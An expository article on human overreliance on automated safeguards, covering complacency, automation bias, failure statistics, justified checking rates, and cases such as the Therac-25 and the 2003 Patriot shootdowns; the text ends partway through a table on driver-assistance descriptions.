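# Overreliance on automated safeguards and training for their rare failures

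## What automated safeguards do and why their rare failures are hard to handle

An automated safeguard is a protection that automatically blocks, corrects or warns of a dangerous state. Examples include dose limits on hospital drug pumps, stall protection on airliners and built-in filters in AI systems. Most safeguards work nearly all the time, which creates a training problem because the operator, the person who uses or supervises the system, has to act when the safeguard fails but rarely sees it fail. After months of correct operation, many operators stop checking and respond late or not at all when a failure occurs.

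Automatic emergency braking in cars, for example, uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. The head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has called the system standard on almost all light vehicles, according to *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking publication Land Line.

One of the two ways a safeguard can fail is a miss, in which it does nothing in a dangerous situation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates the safety of cars in the United States, reported such misses in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). It drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like the one on road workers' clothing, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow. Across all the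 clothing tested, a Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every trial but one. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" mark in the institute's night-time rating, which would not have alerted buyers to the problem because the dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers.

In a false alarm, the safeguard acts even though the situation is harmless. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) reports that Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles because their camera software could trigger sudden braking. Hyundai had found 376 reports connected with the system, including four in which a following vehicle rear-ended the braking car. NHTSA began investigating needless braking by certain Daimler trucks in May 2023, when it had 18 complaints, according to Land Line. By the time it moved on to a full engineering analysis, it had 347 incidents on file, 24 of them categorized as crashes and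 fires.

Designers can usually reduce misses by making a safeguard act more readily, but this also causes more false alarms. How many more depends on how common real danger is. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the safeguard acts in 99% of dangerous situations and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 situations, it acts correctly in 99, gives 999 false alarms and misses one danger. Parasuraman and Riley, who reviewed how people use and fail to use automation, argue that designers often set this trade-off without considering how rare the danger is, and that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect the equipment. The imbalance also matters for training, because operators in this example get plenty of experience with false alarms but almost none with misses.

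### Blocking, correcting and warning

Some safeguards, called interlocks, block a command unless a certain condition holds. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, and a drug pump may block any dose above a fixed limit. While the interlock works, the operator only has to find out why the machine blocked the command. When it fails, the machine accepts a dangerous command just as it would a safe one. The operator's only defence is to check the command before giving it, and a dependable interlock makes that check seem unnecessary.

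Other safeguards correct what the operator or the machine is doing. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies* describes two forms of automatic braking. One adds force when the driver brakes too gently, and the other brakes when the driver does not brake at all. In a miss, the driver has to notice that no correction is coming and make it themselves, perhaps within a second or two. In a false alarm, the driver has to recognise that the intervention is unnecessary and override it.

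Warning devices leave the most to the operator. A forward collision warning sounds or flashes, but NHTSA stresses that it takes no action to avoid the crash. Even when the warning works, the driver must decide what to do and then do it. When the device misses a danger, the driver must also detect it. The driver can't tell from silence alone whether the road is clear or a sensor has failed to detect something.

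### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust in a safeguard from reliance on it, though people often treat them as the same. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. An operator may trust a device but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because the workload is too heavy to manage without it. Training that changes what operators say about a safeguard may therefore not change how they use it.

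Calibrated trust matches how reliable the safeguard is in the current situation. The braking systems that IIHS studied reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make a negligible difference on dark roads, so a driver with calibrated trust expects some help in daylight and almost none on an unlit road at night. Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely it follows differences in capability, and its specificity, which is how closely it attaches to a particular function or mode. A driver who trusts "the car" as a whole has trust with low resolution and low specificity.

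Overreliance means depending on a safeguard more than its reliability justifies. For example, a driver might read messages in slow traffic because they expect the car to brake by itself. Parasuraman and Riley call this "misuse." They use "disuse" for the opposite error, neglecting automation that would have helped.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes call for. A pharmacist who once recalculated every child's dose, and now recalculates one in fifty because the software has never been wrong, is probably complacent. But operators should check a very reliable system less often than a poor one, so checking less does not by itself show complacency. Someone first has to work out how much checking the risk calls for.

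Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output, or its lack of warnings, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a radiologist might examine only the parts of a scan that the software has marked. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka names two kinds of error that can result. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation missed a problem and gave no warning, as when a nurse gives two drugs that react badly together without an alert appearing. A commission error is acting on a false alarm or other wrong automated advice, as when a pilot shuts down the engine named in a warning although the gauges show that the other one is on fire.

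Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research on both, traces them to attention. Experts and beginners alike become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Laziness is therefore a poor explanation for complacency, and urging operators to be careful does not address the cause well.

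### Bainbridge's ironies

NHTSA tells drivers "You Drive, You Monitor" for every level of driver assistance that it lists as on sale. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which dealt mainly with industrial process plants, gave reasons to doubt that people can monitor a machine that nearly always works. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result opposite to the one people had expected.

She begins her argument with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

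Taking over the controls requires skill that fades without use, especially the judgement of when to act and how large an adjustment to make. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may have become an inexperienced one. They can make the process swing above and below its target, then struggle to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy handling. They also have to take over when the plant is already misbehaving and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

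Diagnosis requires knowledge, which also fades without use. People retrieve most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge held that operators develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. They will mostly not retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Operators who take over suddenly also lack knowledge of the current state of the process. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

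Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder still. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When engineers have automated a decision because a computer makes it better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check each step as it happens and can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet the engineers may have considered human judgement inadequate for that decision. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Automatic controls that are working properly can also hide a growing fault in the plant, because they compensate for its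 effects until it is beyond control. She therefore wanted the controls to monitor the process for unusual changes too, and she held that any failure of an automatic system should be obvious.

The final irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

Unlike automation that runs a whole plant, a safeguard may leave people still using the skill it backs up. A driver with automatic braking still steers and brakes all day, so the skill of braking does not fade, though the habit of looking for pedestrians may. A nurse whose pump checks every dose could lose more, because dose arithmetic can drop out of daily work. Anyone planning training should therefore ask which skill the safeguard has taken over and whether ordinary work still exercises it. The argument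 about monitoring applies to safeguards almost in full, since every safeguard needs somebody to notice when it fails to act.

Bainbridge drew on reasoning and scattered studies and did not measure how large these effects are. Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, borrowed her title for *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute. He argues from later accidents that the problems remain unresolved. Accident files are good evidence that such breakdowns happen but weaker evidence of how often, because failures that operators catch in time seldom lead to accidents for anyone to investigate.

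### How rarely one operator meets a failure

Operators get little practice at handling rare safeguard failures from the work itself. A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard should act. Suppose that a safeguard fails once in 10,000 demands and that an operator meets 1,100 demands a year, or about five each working day. The operator would meet an average of 1,100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.11 failures a year, or about one every nine years. A hundred such operators would together meet 110,000 demands and about eleven failures a year.

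Nine years is only an average. If failures are independent, the chance that an operator encounters none in *t* years is (1 − 1/10,000)^(1,100*t*), or very nearly e^(−0.11*t*).

| Years of work | Failures one operator can expect | Chance that the operator meets none | Failures 100 operators can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 90% | 11 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 58% | 55 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 33% | 110 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 4% | 330 |

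After five years, more than half the staff have never seen the safeguard fail, and their confidence in it comes from their own experience. But that experience is weaker evidence than it seems. A run of 1,100 demands without a failure rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only failure rates worse than about one in 370. An operator who has seen no failures in a year therefore cannot distinguish a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 demands from one that fails once in 1,000. The organisation can tell them apart if operators report failures and someone adds up the reports. Eleven failures in 110,000 demands would put the true rate between about one in 5,600 and one in 20,000.

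Real failures also cluster under particular conditions instead of occurring at random. The two cars that did not brake for reflective strips failed to slow for the dummy in every trial with that clothing. If all of a safeguard's failures fall within 1% of the occasions when it is needed, a failure rate of one in 10,000 overall becomes one in 100 on those occasions. A driver who passes roadworks every night may therefore face a much higher failure rate than the average, while someone who never passes them at night may go a lifetime without a failure.

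Making a safeguard more reliable does not remove the difficulty, because operators may get too little practice at catching its failures. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands and operators catch nine failures in ten, then over 110,000 demands it fails 110 times and 11 failures get past them. If the safeguard becomes ten times as reliable but the operators, out of practice, catch only two failures in ten, it fails 11 times and about nine failures get past them. The tenfold improvement has reduced uncaught failures by only about a fifth. These recovery rates are invented, and real operators may do much better, but the example shows why an organisation needs to know how often its own operators catch failures.

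Training therefore starts with measuring how often operators check now and how often they catch a failure. Operators then need to learn how reliable the safeguard is and where it tends to miss. Explanation alone will probably not be enough, since the 2010 review concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Trainees also have to meet failures, in a simulator or at work, although Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a working system fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Practice with expected failures does not cover automation surprise, when operators discover that the automation is not doing what they thought it was, so they need separate practice for the unexpected. Trainers can then adapt these steps for people who supervise AI systems with safeguards of their own. Finally,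 trainers need to test whether trained operators catch a failure they were not told to expect. If they do not, the safeguard may need redesigning.

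## How trust in a safeguard builds, and how to measure overreliance

### How failure-free use lowers checking

Operators often check a new safeguard at first, because their trainers told them to and the device is unfamiliar. But each check takes time from other work, and skipping one has no visible consequence, so they can end up checking far less often without ever deciding to.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey set out an integrated model of how operators come to check automation too little. It begins with complacency potential, an operator's readiness to check too little, which depends on the person's attitudes to technology, how reliable and consistent the automation has been, and how much other work the person has. When this potential is high and the operator is busy, attention drifts from the automated task to the manual ones, or the operator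 looks at only part of the evidence a full check needs. The operator then knows less about the state of the system, which does no harm as long as the automation is right. When the automation fails, the operator overlooks the failure or follows wrong advice.

Each result from a safeguard affects how readily the operator checks later ones. In the positive, or self-reinforcing, loop, correct results raise trust, and the operator puts less effort into checking. When nothing bad follows, the operator learns that checking less was safe, which some psychologists call learned carelessness. In the negative loop, a failure that the operator notices reduces trust and leads them to check more again. A very reliable safeguard produces thousands of correct results for every failure, so nearly all of the operator's experience teaches them to check less. Misses that nobody notices add to this effect because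 the operator experiences them as successes.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested both loops on 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault set off an alarm, an automated aid named a cause and offered to make the repair. Before accepting, the students could check the diagnosis by clicking to view tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test on it. The experimenters had warned them that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. Half the students got a wrong diagnosis at the start. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, every student got a wrong one, and the experimenters counted how many accepted it.

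Trust changed much as the model predicts. Among students who had no early failure in the two-hour session, trust ratings on a ten-point scale rose over the first three half-hour blocks and dropped sharply when the aid failed. One failure affected trust far more than one success did, since students who saw a failure at the start needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial level of trust.

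The positive loop was harder to find in the students' actions. Students who had not met an early failure opened 92.0% of the readings needed for a complete check, compared with 97.4% for those who had. But neither group's share fell significantly over the two hours, and a longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors. Among students with no early failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 3 of 22 after 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Early failure mattered more. Of the 44 students without one, 9 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had one.

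The experiment thus supports the negative loop in both trust and behaviour, but the positive loop only in trust. Two hours is a short time for a habit of checking to weaken, especially just after an instruction to check everything. Checking could well decline more over months at work, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

People do not always rely less on automation after it fails. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes experiments by Riley in which people could choose whether to let automation sort characters into letters and numbers. The proportion of students using the automation did not fall after it failed, although it had been fairly low to begin with, at 35% to 50%. In a follow-on experiment, a third of the pilots kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

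### Constant reliability, changing reliability and a single failure

The best-known evidence that steady automation makes people monitor less comes from a simple flight simulation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen: keeping a target centred with a joystick, keeping two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps, and watching four gauges for readings that drifted out of range. Participants always did the first two by hand. Software corrected most of the gauge drifts, and participants had to catch the rest. The experimenters told them to concentrate on the manual tasks but also to supervise the software, which was not completely reliable.

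Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. When the software caught one, a red light came on. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to respond. In the constant condition, the software caught 14 malfunctions in every block for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. During the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the software caught none of the malfunctions.

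The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. From the second block onwards, the variable group caught significantly more of the software's misses. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the software stopped working entirely, the constant group improved but still did not reach the variable group's level. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who published the finding in a 1993 journal article, also reported that the groups diverged at about 20 minutes. They added that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied.

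The variable group probably did not do better because it saw more failures. Over the first ten blocks, a participant in the variable condition faced 45 misses. Those in the constant condition faced either 20 or 70, and the people who faced 70 did not do significantly better than those who faced 20. Parasuraman and colleagues preferred an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who held that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and strengthen that view each time it behaves the same way. On that account, changes in reliability keep people from settling on a fixed view.

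The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference between the two constant subgroups. Even the better software missed one malfunction in eight, a rate few organisations would accept in a safeguard. The researchers also expected complacency to limit performance at 99% reliability or more, but they had not tested this.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested conditions closer to those of a real safeguard, with automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. More participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten, whether they had a simple monitoring task or a complex one alongside other work. Those who had only the complex task did equally well early and late. A trainer who stages a failure at the start of a session may therefore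 overestimate how well people would catch one later.

Competition for attention explains much of this pattern. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated display. Two attempts to fix this by moving the display to the centre of the screen failed. An analysis of 143 incidents from NASA's aviation reporting system, described by Gawron, also supports this explanation. Distraction by another task was the most common reason for a failure to monitor, and overreliance on automation was listed as a separate reason. People who report their own incidents may prefer to blame distraction, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

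A computer simulation suggests that monitoring can decline without any special motive. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a network of simple connected units that reproduces this decline, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the operator. The simulation makes it plausible that the decline is learned, though other mechanisms could produce the same results in people.

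### What a run without failures proves

One operator's failure-free year is weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable. If the safeguard fails independently on each demand with probability *p*, the chance that it works on all of *n* demands is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Lowering the bound to a small target rate *r* therefore takes about 3/*r* demands without a failure.

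| Successes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a run if the safeguard fails once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | below 0.01% |

After a safeguard has worked 1,000 times in a row, its failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. A safeguard that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of working that many times without a failure. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 successes in a row, or about 27 years for an operator who needs the safeguard 1,100 times a year.

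Only the times a safeguard was needed count as evidence of its reliability. A driver who has made 1,000 trips without the emergency brake failing may have needed it once or never, though every trip can feel like a test of the brake. Even one success is weak evidence, because a brake that fails 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of working the one time it is needed.

The operator must also be able to see the failures. Suppose a pharmacist learns of only one in ten drug interactions that the software misses, because most patients come to no obvious harm. If the pharmacist sees no failures in 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 100. The record also loses much of its value after a software update or a move to a different ward, because past successes may not represent the new conditions. Manufacturers' test results can justify more confidence than personal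 experience does if the tests resemble the operator's work.

People can also underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, as in studies cited by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. One suggested reason is that they expect automation to be perfect, so a few errors strongly affect their judgement. An organisation should therefore measure how reliable its operators think a safeguard is before deciding to make them more suspicious of it.

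### Silence, extra risk and routine use

Operators can also become overreliant without a long run of successes. Someone who uses an alert system may assume all is well when no alert appears. Lyell and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed for nine simulated patients under three conditions: with correct alerts, with no alert software, and with software that failed to flag a real prescribing error.

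Correct alerts cut omission errors by 38.3% in the simpler cases. When the software failed to flag a real error, students made 33.3% more omission errors than with no software. Each student worked through only nine cases, so months of failure-free use of that software cannot have caused the effect. Experienced doctors might do better, or they might have learned to depend on alerts even more.

People may also take more risk because they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. In the 1980s Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. Over about three years, the cars with anti-lock brakes had roughly as many accidents as similar cars without them. Observers posing as ordinary passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes cornered more sharply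 and kept to their lanes less accurately.

Gerald Wilde, a Canadian psychologist, used the taxi study to support the stronger claim that people adjust their behaviour until they return to the level of risk they are willing to accept. If so, safety measures would achieve little unless they changed that level. O'Neill and Williams rejected the theory in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis* (1998), pointing to safety measures that had reduced injuries. The taxi results can also be explained without the theory, because taxi drivers who earn more by driving faster have a reason to speed up when they have better brakes. Other drivers may have less reason to do so.

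Even partial risk compensation can reduce a safeguard's benefit. If a safeguard prevents half of the accidents it is meant to prevent, but drivers get into twice as many dangerous situations because they have it, they will have as many of these accidents as before. To detect risk compensation, a study has to record speed, following distance or similar behaviour, because counting how often drivers check the safeguard would not reveal it.

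A safeguard can also become a routine control. A worker filling a fuel tank should stop at a planned level, with a high-level alarm as protection against mistakes, but may get into the habit of pumping until the alarm sounds. Suppose that workers who try to stop at the planned level overrun it once in 100 fills, and that the alarm fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two are independent, a tank overflows once in 100,000 fills. If workers wait for the alarm every time, a tank overflows once in 1,000 fills with the same alarm.

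The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005 began with an overfilled petrol tank. According to the regulators' 2011 report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*, the tank's level gauge stuck during filling. The control-room alarms took their readings from that gauge, so they stayed silent as the level rose. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it had been left in a position where it could not work. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, but the depot had continued to rely on it.

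Buncefield is stronger evidence of dependence on defective protection than of any one worker's habits. It also shows why the calculation above is optimistic, because a display and an alarm that share a gauge can fail together. If that gauge failed, a worker at such a depot who was waiting for the alarm would have no other reading to check. Supervisors can check the records for this kind of dependence. If an emergency alarm sounds on most fills, people are probably using it to run the process.

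### Setting a justified checking rate

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to the way many studies count a missed automation failure as a sign of complacency. People cannot watch everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To call an operator complacent, an investigator needs to know how often that person looked and how often they should have looked. Merritt and colleagues similarly argue that if complacency requires an error, researchers are defining it partly by the outcome they want it to explain.

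The 1993 gauge experiment illustrates the objection. An uncorrected fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would miss about half of the faults. That might be a sensible rate of checking for someone whose instructions put the manual tasks first. But the variable group caught more than 80% of the faults without doing significantly worse at the manual tasks. The constant group could apparently have given the gauges more attention, though nobody had worked out how much it should have given them.

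Measurement therefore starts with a justified checking rate, which someone should set before looking at what operators do. For separate cases, such as prescriptions, let *b* be the share that contain a dangerous error, *m* the share of those errors that the safeguard misses, *k* the chance that a person's check catches one, *L* the harm that it would cause and *c* the cost of a check. Checking every case is worth it when

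*b* × *m* × *k* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that one order in 200 contains a dose error and that the software misses one error in 100. Then one order in 20,000 contains an error that the software missed. If staff take a minute to check each order and catch nine in ten of these errors, they spend about 370 hours for each error they catch. A hospital may well accept that for a child's chemotherapy but not for a vitamin tablet. Even if nobody has yet seen the software fail, the miss rate *m* should not be set to zero. After 1,000 demands without a failure, a cautious planner would use 3 in 1,000.

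For a continuous process, the interval between checks depends on how fast trouble develops. If a tank would overflow 20 minutes after its gauge sticks, and stopping the flow takes five minutes, somebody has to compare the gauge's reading with another source at least every 15 minutes. If operators have too many other duties to check that often, their workload needs to change.

### Comparing actual checks with the justified rate

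The next step is to record what operators actually do, through system logs, observation or eye tracking. Each level of risk needs its own comparison, because a total can hide a serious problem. Here is an invented example covering one month in a hospital pharmacy.

| Type of order | Orders | Justified checks | Actual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 200 (100%) | 130 (65%) |
| Ordinary | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 240 (6%) |
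| All | 4,200 | 400 | 370 |

Staff made only 30 fewer checks than needed in total, but they left 70 high-risk orders unchecked and made more checks than they needed on ordinary ones. Urging them to check more would probably add mostly unneeded checks on ordinary orders. Breaking the figures down by hour and workload would show whether staff check less late in a shift or when the pharmacy is busy.

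Measuring overreliance also requires defining what counts as a check. Reichenbach and colleagues listed the readings needed to fully confirm each diagnosis and calculated what percentage of them a student had opened before accepting it. This percentage is a better measure than counting any click as a check, because an operator may open only one of five needed screens. They also timed the decision, but decision time did not distinguish students who had experienced an early failure from those who had not.

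People can open every reading they need without taking in what it shows, so a log of their clicks can make their checking look better than it was. Of the 11 students who accepted the aid's final wrong diagnosis, six had opened too few readings and five had opened all they needed. When questioned immediately afterwards, four of those five could not correctly report what the readings had shown. The fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but accepted its diagnosis anyway, without giving a clear reason. By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall the readings they had used. A few questions straight after a decision can therefore reveal poor checking that a click log would miss. Logs of people approving an AI agent's actions have the same weakness.

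### Adding a trust scale

A trust scale helps explain the gap between actual and justified checks. In the simplest version, users rate the safeguard's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before and after a period of use. They should rate a particular function in a particular situation, such as the dose alert for children's orders.

Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to become complacent about automation, using online answers from 475 people. Five of its ten items are about using automation to reduce workload. The other five are about monitoring, with statements such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." People who agreed more with the monitoring items said they would watch automation less often in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while busy (correlation −0.38). Agreement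 with the workload items did not predict how often people said they would watch.

That result compares what people say about monitoring with what they say they would do, so it does not validate the scale against behaviour. The respondents were also mostly ordinary users of low-stakes automation. Still, the monitoring items correlated only weakly (0.16) with a general tendency to trust machines, which is a good reason to ask about trust and checking separately.

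Older questionnaires also have problems. A scale from the early 1990s asked about things like cash machines, and when Merritt's team tried 12 of its items on the new sample, they did not fall into their original groups. The scale does have some link to behaviour. In a study of 40 students described by Gawron, those who scored above the median were worse at monitoring an automated system and at a manual tracking task. Their scores also rose with their scores for boredom and everyday lapses of attention. The scale may partly measure how easily somebody's mind wanders.

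Trust ratings alone are a poor guide to who will catch a failure. In the spacecraft experiment, the students who experienced an early failure regained their trust but kept checking almost everything. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which changes in people's trust and in their estimates of reliability did not predict whether they identified automation failures. A supervisor who used trust ratings to decide who needed retraining would risk passing people who check badly and retraining people who check well.

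The ratings are more useful when compared with the record of checks. An operator who trusts a safeguard highly and checks it less often than is justified may overestimate its reliability, which better information could correct. An operator who distrusts it but skips checks probably lacks the time or means to make them, and explaining the safeguard's limits will not provide either.

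## What to tell operators about how reliable the safeguard is

Operators usually hear about a safeguard from a trainer, a manual or a colleague before they use it. If that first description overstates how reliable the safeguard is, they have a reason to skip checks from their first day, before a run of successes could lead them to. Training that overstated a safeguard's reliability preceded two well-documented sets of accidents, one in hospitals and one in war.

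### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner count six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machines gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries (*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). Only eleven were in use, all in the United States and Canada.

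An operator involved in one of the accidents later testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she believed an overdose was virtually impossible. *The Operator Interface*, a companion text to the investigation, includes her testimony.

The machine stopped often, mostly for reasons unrelated to patient safety. Some of its error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. After a less serious stop, the operator could resume treatment by pressing P, for "proceed," up to five times before the machine forced a complete reset. The operator testified that stops were not unusual, that after a low dose-rate message "you would turn the machine back on," and that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

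So many harmless stops would have dulled most people's response, whatever their training. But her training also ruled out the one interpretation of a message that would have made her stop and call somebody. To an operator who believes an overdose is impossible, a malfunction can only be a nuisance, and restarting the machine is sensible. She couldn't have looked up the danger either. The US Food and Drug Administration noted after one accident that the operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes, and that nothing supplied with the machine indicated that the malfunctions could put a patient at risk.

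Her instructors may well have believed what they taught, because the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was telling hospitals the same thing. In February 1986 it wrote to a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. A clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, had reported one to AECL seven months earlier. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure, as Leveson and Turner point out.

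The reassurance would have been closer to the truth for the previous model, the Therac-20, which had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL chose not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25, which relied more on software. Investigators later found related software faults in the Therac-20, but its hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. A trainer who had learned about safety on the older machine could have described the new one wrongly in good faith.

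### The Patriot crews of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system uses radar and software to detect objects and classify them as aircraft or a type of missile. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In nine, they successfully engaged ballistic missiles. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

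Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, attributes the shootdowns partly to what crews had learned about the software. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, which examined the incidents at the request of the general in charge of air-defence training. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but this information did not reach operator training or the crews' procedures. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its users had adopted a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question."

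The crews' training made this worse. An Army board of inquiry criticised it for "rote drills" when it should have had crews practise using their judgement. Evaluators scored crews on the set routines they had learned, so crews and commanders took good scores to mean that the crews were ready for combat. If the software is always right in a drill, evaluators can't tell whether the crew would question an error.

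The second shootdown happened after commanders had become more cautious. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how, after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battle ordered launchers to "ready," intending only to prepare them, but the units under him were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. He either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. He needed to know that only standby was stopping the system from firing and that his order would remove it, so a general warning that the software can be wrong would not have helped him.

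Hawley warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, and he writes as someone whose advice the Army ignored, but the Army's own board also criticised the training. Besides training, Hawley lists as causes inexperienced crews and a design that gave operators few ways to influence an automatic engagement. Two incidents are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

The Army has since begun teaching trainees that the system is not always right and how to query it to confirm or reject a classification. It also added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a target, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011).

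### Experiments that changed the introduction

Experiments can isolate the effect of an introduction by giving people different descriptions of the same system. In a study published in 2018, Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave 40 people an introduction meant either to raise or to lower their trust in an automated car. The participants then spent 17 minutes on a simulated motorway in a car that drove itself but sometimes needed them to take over. They worked on another task between traffic situations, one of which required them to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

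People whose introduction had promoted trust looked at the road and instruments less than those whose introduction had lowered it. On average, they took control 1.15 seconds later, enough time to travel another 38 metres at 120 km/h. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. If the groups were the same size, a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50. With only these two groups, we can't tell whether the trust-promoting introduction did harm, the trust-lowering one helped, or both.

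In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) varied how well a car's automated steering worked and, independently, what drivers were told about it. The 96 drivers, recruited around Virginia Tech, also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. At the high-capability setting, the steering kept the car centred and handled most curves. At the low-capability setting, the car drifted between the lane markings and could not take curves without help. Half the drivers heard a description of the setting they were using, and half heard a description of the other setting.

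| | Low-capability description | High-capability description |
|---|---|---|
| What the steering does | Small corrections that help keep the car in its lane | Corrections that help keep the car centred in its lane |
| When the driver must step in | Likely, while the feature is active | Perhaps, in rare circumstances |
| Curves on the highway | It may have difficulty | It will handle most of them |
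| Worn lane markings | It may have problems | It should have problems only here |

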